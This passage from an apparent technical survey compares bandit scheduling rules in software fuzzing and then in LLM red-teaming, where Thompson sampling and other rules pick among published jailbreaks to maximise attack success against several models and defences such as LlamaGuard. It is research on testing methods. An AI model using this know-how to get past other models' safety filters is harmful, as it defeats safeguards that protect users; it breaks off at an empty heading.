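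Yue and colleagues compared EcoFuzz with six AFL-type fuzzers on 14 programs, using more than 490 days of processor time. EcoFuzz found 2.14 times as many paths as AFL with 32% fewer tests, or about three times as many paths per test. This is a far larger gain than T-Scheduler's, but the baseline was also weaker. AFL starts work on each seed with its exhaustive stage, which Yue and colleagues consider less effective than random changes. Some of EcoFuzz's gain may therefore come from wasting fewer tests on that stage rather than from picking better seeds. Other groups have since re-tested EcoFuzz, and the next section covers their results.

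### SyzVegas: testing an operating system

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs use it by making system calls, such as a request to open a file. Google's kernel fuzzer, Syzkaller, tests the kernel with sequences of these calls. It divides its time among three tasks: generating a sequence from scratch, mutating an old one, and "triaging" a promising one by checking that its result is repeatable and removing unnecessary calls.

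The fuzzer Syzkaller follows priorities that experts set by hand. It does triage first, then mutates each new seed 100 times, and otherwise generates one new sequence for every 99 mutations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found in *SYZVEGAS* (2021) that this often backfires. Mutating one seed 100 times produces more new seeds, each due 100 mutations of its own, so the fuzzer spends its time on one family of seeds and never gets to many of the others.

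SyzVegas replaces the fixed plan with two bandit rules based on EXP3. One chooses the task, and the other chooses the seed whenever the task is mutation. The basic reward compares the time a task took with the time its discoveries would normally take:

reward = c × T/C − t

Here c is the amount of new coverage from the task, t is the time it took, and T and C are the total time and total coverage so far. Suppose the fuzzer has covered 100,000 edges (steps between blocks of code) in 36,000 seconds, an average of 0.36 seconds per edge. A task that finds five new edges in half a second scores 5 × 0.36 − 0.5 = 1.3. A task that finds nothing scores −0.5 if it takes half a second and −2 if it takes two seconds. This scoring keeps the 2013 idea of counting success per unit of time and penalises slow failures more than quick ones.

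Triage is harder to reward because its benefits come later, through the mutations it makes possible. SyzVegas therefore gives triage a share of the reward from every later mutation of the seed. Similar delays may also have led to poor choices by Watkins's protocol fuzzer.

Wang and colleagues compared SyzVegas with ordinary Syzkaller on Linux kernel 5.6.13, running each ten times. After 24 hours, SyzVegas's median coverage was 38.7% higher. Learning only which seeds to use raised coverage by 23.2%. Learning only which task to do helped in the early hours, but the lead was gone by the end of the 24 hours. Combining the two worked better because the task rule generated many new sequences at the start, and these became strong seeds for the seed rule to use later. After a few hours, the task rule settled on much the same priorities as Syzkaller's experts had chosen.

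This gain may partly come from correcting a poor setting in Syzkaller, since the 100 compulsory mutations could be reduced without a bandit rule. Wang and colleagues tried simple changes like this, such as requiring fewer mutations and generating more inputs at the start, but none produced a satisfactory improvement or worked across different kernels and starting seeds.

In a seven-day test, the lead shrank to 15.0%. SyzVegas found 24 different crashes and Syzkaller found 16, although about half of SyzVegas's crashes appeared in only one of its ten runs. The two bandit rules took only 2.1% of the running time.

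Wang and colleagues also put their seed rule into EcoFuzz and ran it on 12 ordinary programs. It reached more code than EcoFuzz's own rule on four of them, less on two and about the same on six. They say that accounting for time helps less here than in kernel fuzzing because inputs to ordinary programs take similar amounts of time to run.

These results support learning which seeds to use, but they provide little evidence about Thompson sampling. Wang and colleagues chose EXP3 because it can react to changing rewards, and left other learning rules to future work. Thompson sampling beat rules based on EXP3 in Koike and colleagues' experiment on mutation operators, but individual operators don't become less productive with use as seeds do. A direct comparison of Thompson sampling and EXP3 on seeds would be more useful than either result.

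### ChatHTTPFuzz: testing connected devices

*ChatHTTPFuzz* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) looks for weaknesses in the software behind the web pages used to change settings on routers, cameras and other connected devices. It uses a language model, GPT-4o, to mark which parts of a web request the fuzzer can change and to write further requests based on the device's code. The resulting templates serve as seeds. A modified form of Thompson sampling then chooses among them, counting a test as a success if it reaches new code or exposes a vulnerability.

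The rule draws a success rate θ for each template in the usual way and then adjusts it:

score = θ × (1 + M) × (1 + E)

M is larger for templates with more possible values to try. E is larger for templates that the fuzzer has used less:

E = log(average uses per template + 1) / log(uses of this template + 1)

If the average template has been used 100 times, one used 1,000 times has E = 0.67 and one used ten times has E = 1.92. The second factor then multiplies the ratio of the less-used template's score to the other's by 1.75. Thompson sampling already returns to arms with short records, so this adds more exploration. The change is usually milder than T-Scheduler's, because the logarithms make E fall slowly as a template gets more uses, while T-Scheduler can divide a feature's score by roughly its number of successes. Each round, the fuzzer works on the top tenth of the templates instead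 of only the best one.

On 14 devices, ChatHTTPFuzz found 103 vulnerabilities, 13 times as many as Boofuzz, Snipuzz and Mutiny. Of these, 23 received official identifiers in the public catalogue of security flaws. But the experiment compared whole tools, and the other three had no language model to write their templates, so the result doesn't show how much Thompson sampling contributed. To isolate the scheduler, an experiment would give two fuzzers the same templates and have one choose among them by Thompson sampling and the other at random.

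The competing fuzzers were also fairly easy to beat. In 2025, *WingMuzz Blackbox Testing of IoT Protocols via Two dimensional Fuzzing Schedule* reported that another device fuzzer found ten bugs, while none of its six competitors, including Boofuzz and Snipuzz, found more than three. The fuzzer's coverage lead was 42% over Boofuzz but only 12% over ChatAFL, which also uses a language model.

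## Competitions and independent re-tests of fuzzers

Most of the fuzzing results so far come from developers testing their own fuzzers. They chose the target programs, the length of the runs, the rival fuzzers and the measure of success, and any of these choices can favour the new fuzzer, even unintentionally. Independent re-tests and competitions leave fewer of these choices to the developers. The few that include a bandit rule have had mixed results. EcoFuzz did worse than plain AFL when other researchers measured it differently, while BandFuzz, which uses Thompson sampling to choose among whole fuzzers, won a public competition in 2024.

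### How a test can mislead

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (*Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, 2018) examined 32 fuzzing papers and found a problem with the experiments in every one. To see whether the problems mattered, they compared AFL with AFLFast, a variant that spends more time fuzzing seeds that follow rarely taken paths.

On the program nm, one run of AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one run of AFLFast found about 800, but over 30 runs the medians were 400 for AFL and nearly 1,250 for AFLFast. Nearly three fifths of the 32 papers seemed to compare single runs. With one set of seeds, AFL was ahead on nm after six hours, but AFLFast was ahead after 24 hours. Starting from an empty file, AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashes in nm, but starting from a small valid file it found 24, and AFL found 23. AFLFast generally did better than AFL on nm and similar tools, but not on two image-processing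 programs.

Crash counts can greatly overstate how many bugs a fuzzer has found. On one program, nine patches fixed all 57,142 crashes that AFL's method counted as unique. AFLFast found many more of these crashes than AFL but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs. Coverage is a safer measure, but Klees and colleagues warn that it may be only weakly linked to the number of bugs found.

Practice had improved only partly when *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 papers published between 2018 and 2023. Most ran their fuzzers for at least 24 hours, but 63% used no statistical test and 55% used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment. Three runs per fuzzer can never give a significant result on the usual test, which compares only the order of the scores. There are 20 ways to divide six ranked runs equally between two fuzzers, and in two of them one fuzzer takes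 all three top places. Equally good fuzzers would therefore produce such a result 10% of the time, which is above the usual 5% limit.

The 150 papers also had little overlap in their targets. They used 753 different programs, 76% of which appeared in only one paper. Many papers cited entries in the public catalogue of security flaws as proof of real-world value. Schloegel and colleagues checked 339 such entries and found that developers had fixed or acknowledged only 43%, although another 26% were not yet public. The 23 entries credited to ChatHTTPFuzz are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

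Some of these shortcuts probably do more harm than others. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) found that cutting the number of runs from 20 to five barely changed the fuzzers' scores or the conclusions about which was better, but the run length needed varied by target. Some of the bandit experiments described earlier, such as those by Koike and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues, were more careful than average.

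### EcoFuzz and DARWIN

Schloegel and colleagues also re-examined eight published fuzzers, two of which learn during the run. One of those two was EcoFuzz, the bandit scheduler for seeds, whose inventors had reported that it found far more paths than AFL in fewer tests. The re-test used three programs on which EcoFuzz had found the most paths, but measured the branches covered over time. EcoFuzz covered fewer branches than AFL on all three programs. It covered fewer than AFLFast on two and about the same number on the third.

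A program can have far more paths than branches. For example, ten independent yes-or-no decisions create 1,024 possible paths but only 20 branches, and two inputs can cover all the branches if one leads to "yes" every time and the other to "no". A fuzzer can therefore keep finding new paths through code it has already covered. EcoFuzz's inventors replied that they had designed it to find more paths per test rather than more branches per hour, and agreed that it may cover fewer branches on some programs. The re-test changed both what was counted and how the budget was measured, so it doesn't show which change made EcoFuzz lose its lead.

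Karamcheti and colleagues also counted paths in 2018. Their method did better when re-tested, as Koike and colleagues rebuilt it and their version still beat AFL++ on code coverage.

The other learning fuzzer was DARWIN, which won a distinguished paper award in 2023. It uses an evolutionary algorithm instead of a bandit rule to adjust how often it picks each mutation operator. Schloegel and colleagues built a copy that changed these frequencies at random at regular intervals, and found no significant difference in coverage between the copy and the original. DARWIN ranked above AFL in their tests, but they couldn't show that learning contributed to this result.

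Unless testers compare a bandit fuzzer with a copy of it that chooses at random, its gain could come from any of the other changes its developers made.

### Random mutation is a strong rival

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *One Fuzzing Strategy to Rule Them All*, showed how large those other changes can be. They studied Havoc, AFL's name for stacking random mutation operators on a seed, which many fuzzers include as an extra. They ran Havoc by itself from a single seed and compared it with seven published fuzzers on 12 programs, with five runs of 24 hours each.

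Havoc alone covered more code than five of the seven fuzzers, about as much as MOpt, and less than QSYM. MOpt already spent two thirds of its time on Havoc, and QSYM used three processor threads instead of one. The researchers then changed six of the fuzzers so that each spent half of the same 24 hours on Havoc. The table shows the average number of edges covered.

| Fuzzer | Hours of Havoc by default | Edges by default | Edges with 12 hours of Havoc |
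|---|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 0.8 | 8,725 | 30,877 |
| AFL | 0.9 | 11,233 | 31,170 |
| FairFuzz | 3.1 | 19,296 | 30,163 |
| MTFuzz | 0 | 20,148 | 31,027 |
| Neuzz | 0 | 21,413 | 30,836 |
| MOpt | 16.3 | 31,361 | 32,633 |
| Havoc alone | 24 | 31,126 | – |

With default settings, the best of the six fuzzers covered 3.6 times as much code as the worst. With more Havoc, the gap shrank to 8%. Neuzz and MTFuzz use neural networks to decide where to alter an input, but they ended up performing about as well as AFL.

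Wu and colleagues then added a bandit to Havoc. The bandit first chooses one of seven stack sizes, then chooses between operators that change small units, such as a bit or a byte, and operators that change whole chunks. Havoc still picks operators at random within the chosen type. Both choices get a reward of 1 if the altered input reaches a new edge. Since one size and one type apply to the whole input, there is little doubt about which choice to credit.

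The rule is UCB1-Tuned, not Thompson sampling. It works like UCB1 but gives a smaller exploration bonus to arms whose rewards vary little. If an arm succeeds once in 1,000 tests, its bonus eventually shrinks to about a sixteenth of the maximum. Ordinary UCB1 explores too much when successes are this rare, which may be why it did much worse than Thompson sampling in Koike and colleagues' experiment.

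The bandit version covered 34,574 edges on average, 11.1% more than Havoc alone. This is good evidence that learning can beat random choice, because the baseline was the same random stage without the bandit. But Wu and colleagues were now testing their own method, on the same 12 programs they got the idea from.

Replacing AFL's usual schedule with purely random stacks multiplied its coverage by 2.8, and the bandit's learning added another 11%. Someone who made both changes at once and compared the result only with AFL would report a threefold gain, but almost all of it would come from the random stacks.

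### BandFuzz: whole fuzzers as arms

No fuzzer is best on every program, so a tester with several might let a bandit rule divide the time among them. *BandFuzz* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with ten fuzzers that take turns on one processor core. In each round, Thompson sampling picks a fuzzer, which receives all the seeds the others have found and runs for about two minutes.

The reward favours branches that have resisted earlier attempts. For each newly covered branch, the fuzzer earns

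c = t − s

where t is the current round and s is the round in which any of the fuzzers first reached the block of code just before the branch. Suppose the fuzzers reached a block in round 10 but nobody got past a difficult check there until round 200. The fuzzer that gets past it earns 190 points. It earns nothing for easy branches just behind the check, since it reached the code before them in the same round.

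BandFuzz adds up the points and rescales the total to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest totals so far. It then converts this score to a success or a failure at random, using Agrawal and Goyal's method for fractional rewards. Every two hours, BandFuzz resets all the curves to Beta(1, 1), because a fuzzer that is good at finding easy branches early may be useless later.

This leaves only about 60 rounds between resets, or six per fuzzer, which is fewer than the ten attempts per attack family in the red-teaming example. But each round contains much more information than a single attack, since a fuzzer that runs 500 inputs a second runs 60,000 in two minutes.

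Shi and colleagues tested BandFuzz on 21 programs from FuzzBench, with ten runs of 24 hours each. Its average coverage score was 95.3, where 100 would mean matching the best run of any fuzzer on every program. AFL++ scored 94.5 and honggfuzz was third with 81.6. The gap between BandFuzz and AFL++ is below the 1% that FuzzBench treats as chance. BandFuzz beat AFL++ by more than a point on five programs, lost by 13 points on one and was within a point on the other 15.

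Shi and colleagues explain that AFL++ was usually the best of the ten, so BandFuzz gave it most of the time. The rule had found the right arm, but a tester who simply started with the fuzzer at the top of a fixed ranking would have done about as well. (AFL++ had come last in Wu and colleagues' test. It has since dropped the exhaustive stage by default, and Shi and colleagues also switched on a feature that helps it pass difficult checks.)

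BandFuzz did much better than brute force. On four of the programs, Shi and colleagues replaced Thompson sampling with random choice and left the rest of BandFuzz unchanged. Coverage fell by about 22%, compared with 9.6% when they removed the shared seeds, 8.1% when they removed the resets and 5.8% when they removed the special reward.

The 22% may be higher than a tester should expect on other programs. The choice of fuzzer matters little when all of them do about equally well, but on some of these four programs they differed unusually widely. On lcms, the colour-management library, AFL++ scored 93 and most of the others about 30, so giving every fuzzer the same chance wasted most of the day. Three of the four programs were also among the five where BandFuzz had clearly beaten AFL++.

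The same caution applies to a comparison with autofz, an earlier tool that gives every fuzzer a short trial and then more time to those that did best. With the same eight fuzzers, BandFuzz covered 16.0% more code than autofz on average over 25 programs. Two programs account for nearly two thirds of this gain, and the median gain was only about 5%. BandFuzz also shares seeds more often and uses a different reward, so not all of the difference comes from Thompson sampling.

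DARWIN came last in the FuzzBench test with a score of 58.5, although Schloegel and colleagues had earlier ranked it above AFL on the same platform. It crashed before the end of its day-long runs on 13 of the 21 programs, so its low rank reflects these crashes as well as its method.

### The 2024 competition

BandFuzz has also won a contest that its inventors did not run. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (2024) describes the contest, an annual event at a software testing workshop. Five teams entered fuzzers, and the organisers ran each one for 24 hours. The teams saw results on a preliminary set of programs before the organisers used the full set for the final ranking.

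The main measure was the mutation score. The organisers planted small faults, called mutations, in each program and counted how many a fuzzer's inputs exposed. This is closer to counting bugs than code coverage is, because an input can run a faulty line without revealing the fault. But Schloegel and colleagues warn that planted bugs are often easier to find than real ones.

SoS-VO's *Pioneering an AI-driven Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis* reports that BandFuzz took first place. According to Shi and colleagues, it exposed the most faults on six of the eight programs and had an average score of 98, compared with 86 for the runner-up. The clearest difference was on jsoncpp, a library for reading data files, where BandFuzz exposed 1,150 faults and no rival exposed more than 686. This difference would not have been visible in coverage scores, because every fuzzer had a perfect coverage score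 on jsoncpp in the FuzzBench test.

This is the strongest independent result for a fuzzer that uses Thompson sampling. But it applies to the whole tool, which combines ten fuzzers and shares seeds among them, and the contest included no version of BandFuzz that chose fuzzers in turn or at random. Shi and colleagues' published results also omit AFL++, the only fuzzer that had nearly matched BandFuzz on coverage.

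A different measure might have produced a different winner. In 2023, the organisers had judged eight fuzzers on coverage and bugs (Liu, Metzman and colleagues, *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, 2023). They changed the measure again for 2025. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 Fuzzing Track* (2025) explains that two fuzzers can cover the same number of edges but share almost none of them, so the new score rewards a fuzzer for reliably finding edges that others miss.

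### AutoFuzz: choosing the bug detector as well

A fuzzer detects a bug only if the program visibly fails, and some memory errors do no immediate damage. Testers can add a sanitizer, a set of checks that makes the program crash as soon as such an error happens. The most widely used sanitizer, AddressSanitizer, makes programs run about half as fast. By the break-even rule, it is worth using only if it makes each test at least twice as likely to reveal a bug, which depends on the program.

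*AutoFuzz* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats each combination of fuzzer and sanitizer as an arm. Most of the programs tested had six arms, which paired either AFL++ or MOpt with AddressSanitizer, another sanitizer or no sanitizer. The reward combines new coverage with crashes, and a repeat of a known crash counts a tenth as much as a new one.

AutoFuzz uses EXP3 instead of Thompson sampling. Gao and colleagues argue that the arms' rewards are neither steady nor independent, because all the fuzzers draw on the same growing set of seeds. BandFuzz handles the same problem by resetting its curves. Gao and colleagues found that EXP3 did better than UCB1, and Shi and colleagues suggest EXP3 as a possible improvement to BandFuzz.

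The main test covered 13 programs, with five 12-hour runs each, and included a round-robin scheduler that gave every arm equal time. AutoFuzz found more vulnerabilities than round-robin on six programs, the same number on four and fewer on three. It did best where most of the arms were poor. On pdftotext, for example, the three of five arms that used a sanitizer did poorly, but round-robin still spent 60% of its time on them. On the network tool tcpdump, AutoFuzz found about nine fewer vulnerabilities than AFL++ with AddressSanitizer alone.

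Learning can't explain all of the wins, however. AutoFuzz was the only method to find any vulnerabilities in cflow and flvmeta, but on both programs it still divided its time almost equally among the six arms, giving each between 13% and 21% (an equal share is 17%). Differences this small are unlikely to determine whether a fuzzer finds any bugs, so the order of the turns or some other detail of how AutoFuzz runs may be the cause.

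One would expect EXP3 to produce these nearly equal shares on a short test. AutoFuzz changes arms every eight minutes, so it makes only 90 choices in 12 hours, an average of 15 per arm.

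## Experiments on language models: choosing from a fixed list of attacks

A tester with 300 attempts and 30 attack families has about ten attempts per family, fewer than AutoFuzz had per arm. Two studies from 2026 tried bandit rules on lists of published jailbreaks. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October) used a few hundred attempts at most in each test, and Thompson sampling clearly beat a fixed ranking only when the ranking was out of date. Shukla and colleagues (June) let their rules learn from thousands of attempts before the test, and Thompson sampling then beat random choice by 37 percentage points.

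### Five attempts per request

The October experiment tested three targets (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2) with the 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues had rebuilt. The requests came from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a collection of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. Each policy had up to five attempts per request and moved on after the first success. The main measure was Success@K, the share of requests for which an attack succeeded within K attempts, so Success@1 is the success rate of a policy's first choices.

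The researchers compared four policies:

- The fixed ranking tries attacks in order of their past success rates, and the order is the same for every request.
- Thompson sampling works as described earlier, with the past rates counting as only five attempts per attack.
- In the third policy, a language model ranks all 30 attacks for each request. It sees the past rates and short descriptions of the target and the attacks. Its instructions are to put the fit between attack, request and target first, and to vary the techniques near the top.
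- The fourth policy combines the language model's ranking with the results so far.

The 50 requests behind the past rates came from an older collection called AdvBench. The fixed ranking depends on someone already having run all 30 attacks on these requests, which takes 1,500 attempts. *JailbreakBench* also took 18% of its requests from AdvBench, so the past rates are a better guide here than they would be for a new kind of request.

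The table shows Success@1 and then Success@5, in percent. The last three rows are for GPT-5.2 with a defence added.

| Target | Fixed ranking | Thompson sampling | Language model's ranking | Language model with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92 / 99 | 86.2 / 99 | 92 / 99 | 92 / 99 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 59 / 90 | 49.8 / 87 | 59 / 90 | 55 / 90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36 / 77 | 43.2 / 77.6 | 39 / 79 | 44 / 79.8 |
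| with Backtranslation | 12 / 62 | 25.4 / 62.2 | 31 / 67 | 39 / 67 |
| with SmoothLLM | 27 / 51 | 26.2 / 54.8 | 27 / 54 | 27.6 / 55 |
| with LlamaGuard | 3 / 19 | 5.4 / 25.4 | 5 / 28 | 14 / 34.6 |

### When the past data are good

Thompson sampling's first choice succeeded less often than the top attack in the fixed ranking, by about six points on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and nine on Gemma-4-26B. By the fifth attempt, the gap had closed on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and shrunk to three points on Gemma-4-26B.

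The small weight on past data probably explains much of the loss. Suppose one attack used to succeed 90% of the time and another 80%. If the past data count as five attempts, the starting curves are Beta(5.5, 1.5) and Beta(5, 2), and the weaker attack has the higher draw 37% of the time. If they count as 50 attempts, that falls to about 9%. The rule therefore spent some of its first attempts checking a ranking that was already right. But a heavier weight would also have made it slower to abandon a wrong ranking, so no single setting would have been best for the whole table.

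On GPT-5.2, by contrast, Thompson sampling did better on the first attempt even without a defence. Its first choices succeeded on 43.2% of the new requests, compared with 36% for JAIL-CON-CVT, the first attack in the fixed ranking. At least one other attack must have worked better on these requests than on the old ones. After five attempts, the two policies had nearly equal success rates.

Differences of a few points in this table mean little, because there were only 100 requests. A success rate of 40% on 100 requests has a standard error of about five points. Comparisons between policies are somewhat more precise than that, because all four were tested on the same requests.

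### When a defence makes the ranking stale

Of the three defences, backtranslation infers from the target's reply what request could have produced it, which can expose a disguised request. SmoothLLM runs several slightly altered copies of a prompt and combines the outcomes. LlamaGuard is a separate model that screens prompts and replies.

With Backtranslation, Thompson sampling more than doubled the success rate of the first attempt, from 12% to 25.4%. But its lead over the old ranking shrank to 51.6% against 50% after three attempts, and 62.2% against 62% after five, because the old ranking had the wrong attack in first place but still had useful ones near the top. Learning saved the tester time by reducing the average number of attempts per request about 5%, from 3.39 to 3.21, but it didn't expose more requests on which the target could fail.

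LlamaGuard changed the ranking more. The best attack against it, AIR, had been seventh, so a tester who follows the old order and stops after five attempts never tries it. The fixed ranking succeeded on 19% of requests after three attempts, and its fourth and fifth attacks added no successes. Thompson sampling was slightly behind after three attempts, at 17.6%, but reached 25.4% after five because its random draws sometimes brought lower-ranked attacks into the first five places. However, it had only about 25 successes in more than 440 attempts to learn from, and it didn't learn to put a good attack first. Its first attempts succeeded only 5.4% of the time.

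The researchers also measured how much the defence changed the requests' difficulty, defined as the share of the 30 attacks that fail on a request. They plotted cumulative curves of difficulty for the old and new requests. The largest vertical gap between the curves was 0.08 without a defence and 0.63 with LlamaGuard. The small gap without a defence suggests that the past data came from GPT-5.2 itself, which is a much better source than an earlier model would be.

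The change in the order of the attacks is stronger evidence that a ranking has become stale than the change in difficulty. A defence that halved every attack's success rate would make all the requests harder but leave the ranking unchanged.

### Starting with no past data

The researchers then removed the past rates. Thompson sampling started from flat curves. The language model saw only the descriptions, plus the new results in the version with feedback. A random order replaced the fixed ranking. The table again shows Success@1 and Success@5.

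| Target | Random order | Thompson sampling | Language model's ranking | Language model with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15 / 83 | 78 / 96 | 47 / 96 | 47 / 97 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 18 / 74 | 47 / 80 | 34 / 82 | 50 / 82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 / 19 | 40 / 64 | 20 / 55 | 32 / 61 |

The experiment on GPT-5.2 is the closest real case to the tester with 30 attack families and 300 attempts. Thompson sampling succeeded on 64 of the 100 requests, using between 278 and 302 attempts in total, a range inferred from its success rates. The random order succeeded on 19 requests and used about 460 attempts.

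The results for the random-order baseline appear to come from a single shuffled list, used for every request, that happened to begin with a weak attack. If the researchers had averaged over many orders, every attack would have had an equal chance of being in each of the first three places. Each place would then add at most as many successes as the first, so Success@3 could not exceed three times Success@1. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Success@1 was 15%, which gives a limit of 45%, but Success@3 was 72%. On Gemma-4-26B, the limit was 54% and Success@3 was 62%.

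The comparison on DeepSeek-V4-Pro is therefore unfair to random choice. The first three attacks on the list together succeed on 72% of requests, so their success rates must average at least 24%, well above the first attack's 15%. Another shuffle might have put a stronger attack first and considerably reduced Thompson sampling's 63-point lead.

On GPT-5.2 the baseline was probably less misleading. By a second measure of difficulty in the study, adding LlamaGuard lowered the average success rate of the 30 attacks by at most about eight percentage points. Few attacks got past LlamaGuard, so the average without it was probably not much above 10%. A typical random order would then succeed on the first attempt about 10% of the time, which is twice the reported 5% but far below Thompson sampling's 40%.

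Thompson sampling's results without past data may also come from a single run. All nine published percentages are whole numbers, which would be very unlikely if they were averages of five runs. With past data, its percentages are averages over five orders of the requests, so many of them end in a fraction such as 0.2 or 0.6.

Without the past data, Thompson sampling scored only 3.2 points lower on the first attempt against GPT-5.2, but 13.6 points lower after five attempts. It could find one good attack quickly, but it had too few results to rank the next four well. A tester who wants to know whether any attack in the library works on each request needs those four too.

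### Query order, tokens and a language model's advice

Because Thompson sampling learns as it goes, its results depend on which requests come first. An early run of unusually hard requests can make a good attack look poor. Across five request orders, Success@5 varied by two to eight points, depending on the target and defence. The range was eight points with SmoothLLM, where Thompson sampling's average lead over the fixed ranking was 3.8 points, and seven with LlamaGuard, where its average lead was 6.4. A tester who ran it only once could easily have seen a smaller lead or none.

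The language model with feedback varied by at most two points. It had the best or equal best Success@1 in all six conditions except Gemma-4-26B. Its advantage was largest with Backtranslation and LlamaGuard, perhaps because it could match attacks to individual requests and avoid starting with several similar attacks. Without past data, however, plain Thompson sampling succeeded more often on the first attempt against DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.2. A few dozen results seem to be a better guide to which attacks work than descriptions of the attacks.

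The advice also uses tokens. Against undefended GPT-5.2, the language model processed about 11,900 tokens per request to produce its ranking, while the attacks themselves used 2,446. About 90% of the ranking tokens came from a cache, because the descriptions don't change between requests, and providers usually charge less for cached text. The remaining 1,200 or so were uncached. Here, the language model with feedback had a slightly higher success rate than Thompson sampling but used about as many attack tokens. With Backtranslation, the advice cut attack tokens from 4,341 to 2,715, which could offset the uncached ranking tokens.

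Counting tokens instead of attempts can change which method does better. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Thompson sampling needed more attempts per request than the fixed ranking (1.22 compared with 1.14) but 40% fewer attack tokens (813 compared with 1,366). The top-ranked attack evidently used many tokens, and Thompson sampling sometimes tried attacks that used fewer. This was luck, since its reward did not account for token use. On Gemma-4-26B, Thompson sampling also made more attempts than the fixed ranking but used 10% fewer tokens.

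One attempt can take many more queries with some attacks than with others. Of the 30 attacks, Fang and colleagues classify six as methods that revise their prompts in response to the target's replies, and five more as methods that sample several candidates. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes the same problem for attacks in general, comparing one that runs for 500 steps with another that changes the prompt once. Success rates don't measure this difference in effort, so the study proposes a score that discounts each success by the number of steps it took. A bandit rule could use a reward of this kind, or divide its draws by the amount of budget each attack uses, as the budgeted rules do.

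### Learning first, testing later

Shukla and colleagues gave their rules far more data. They used 70 jailbreaks, 15 open-weight models, and 11,279 requests. They set aside 1,248 requests for the final test, which left up to about 10,000 for learning, or about 140 attempts per jailbreak on average. In the main experiment, each rule learned from the learning requests, stopped updating, and then chose one jailbreak for each test request.

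The researchers had already run every jailbreak on every request, which took about 790,000 queries per model and nearly 12 million in all. The bandit experiments replayed these stored results, giving each rule only the ones it would have received in live testing. They could therefore compare Thompson sampling with Randomised Weighted Majority, which uses the results of all 70 jailbreaks on every learning request. A real tester would need 70 times as many queries for that rule as for Thompson sampling.

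The next table comes from a version of the test in which the rules had learned only on topics other than the one being tested. For example, they learned on finance, law and three other topics before being tested on requests about healthcare. The percentages are averages over the six topics and the 15 models.

| Rule | Results seen per learning request | Uses the content of the request | Success rate |
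|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised Weighted Majority | 70 | No | 86.2% |
| Thompson sampling | 1 | No | 84.6% |
| EXP3 | 1 | No | 73.0% |
| LinUCB | 1 | Yes | 69.7% |
| SquareCB | 1 | Yes | 54.1% |
| LinearCB | 1 | Yes | 47.2% |

Thompson sampling came within two points of the rule that had full information. In the main experiment, where the learning requests covered all the topics, every rule's average was within about six points of its value in this table. Thompson sampling beat a uniform random choice of jailbreak by 37 points in that experiment, and EXP3 beat random choice by 27. EXP3 may have trailed Thompson sampling partly because it keeps picking at random for a fixed share of attempts, which would be about 13% under the standard setting for a test of this length.

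Uniform choice is a weak baseline here. The 37-point gap implies a success rate between 42% and 54%, while the models answered 44% of the test requests with no jailbreak. Many of the jailbreaks on the list made little difference or lowered the success rate. When the researchers kept only the ten jailbreaks with the worst average results, uniform choice fell to about 20%, less than half the rate with no jailbreak. Thompson sampling still reached at least 50% with those ten, because a jailbreak with a poor average can work well on one particular model.

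A better comparison is with always using one jailbreak that works well on most models. The best of these, Libertas, had an average success rate of 73%, roughly 12 points below Thompson sampling. The gap was much larger on some models. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Thompson sampling reached 49% and Libertas only 6%.

The contextual rules did worse than Thompson sampling although they had more information. LinearCB was about as good as choosing at random. Shukla and colleagues say the reason isn't entirely clear, but they suspect the numerical descriptions of the prompts and the models that made predictions from them. They had compressed each description to between 10 and 32 numbers, which may have removed the information needed to match requests to jailbreaks. The topic experiment also suggests a simpler reason. If a jailbreak that works on finance requests also works on healthcare requests, knowing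 the content of a request doesn't help much in choosing a jailbreak. None of the three contextual rules was a version of Thompson sampling, so these results don't rule out that a contextual version of it would do better.

Thompson sampling depended heavily on the learning phase. When the rules started on the test requests with no earlier results, and with about 18 attempts per jailbreak, every rule that receives one result at a time did significantly worse. Randomised Weighted Majority performed about the same, because its first request gave it a result for all 70 jailbreaks.

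### A test order chosen to mislead brute force

Shukla and colleagues also describe a brute-force tester with a limited budget. It uses as many attempts for learning as Thompson sampling does but divides them equally among the jailbreaks. With 70 jailbreaks and about 10,000 attempts, it can try every jailbreak on each of the first 143 requests. It then applies the jailbreak with the highest success rate to every test request.

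On Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, this procedure chose a jailbreak labelled octal-encode, which succeeded on 5.1% of the test requests. Thompson sampling reached 67.2% after learning from the same requests in the same order. But the researchers had searched for an order in which the first requests favoured a poor jailbreak. If octal-encode works on about 5% of requests, it succeeds on around 500 in the learning set, more than enough to fill the first 143 places in the order.

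If the requests were in random order, such a mistake would almost never happen. With 143 results per jailbreak, the typical error in a measured success rate is at most about four points, so a jailbreak with a true rate of 5% has no realistic chance of ranking first. The tester would more often confuse two strong jailbreaks, but would lose little by it. If the best two succeed 85% and 80% of the time, the tester ranks them correctly about 87% of the time and otherwise picks the one with the five-point lower success rate. A brute-force tester who shuffled the requests first would probably have done nearly as well as Thompson sampling.

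The result does show that brute force can fail badly if the first requests are unrepresentative, for instance because the tester works through a file sorted by topic. EXP3 has guarantees for any order of requests, even one that an opponent chooses. Shukla and colleagues claim this for bandit rules in general, but their own summary lists Thompson sampling among the rules that assume fixed success rates. They chose the order in this experiment to mislead brute force, and someone could choose another to mislead Thompson sampling, for example by starting with the requests on which the best jailbreak fails.

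The main experiment's design also gives brute force an advantage that the comparison doesn't show. Successes during the learning phase don't count, so the tester has no reason to favour strong jailbreaks while learning. The top-two version of Thompson sampling, described earlier, would suit this task better than the ordinary version. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) favours it when the length of the learning phase matters.

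### Why the two studies differ

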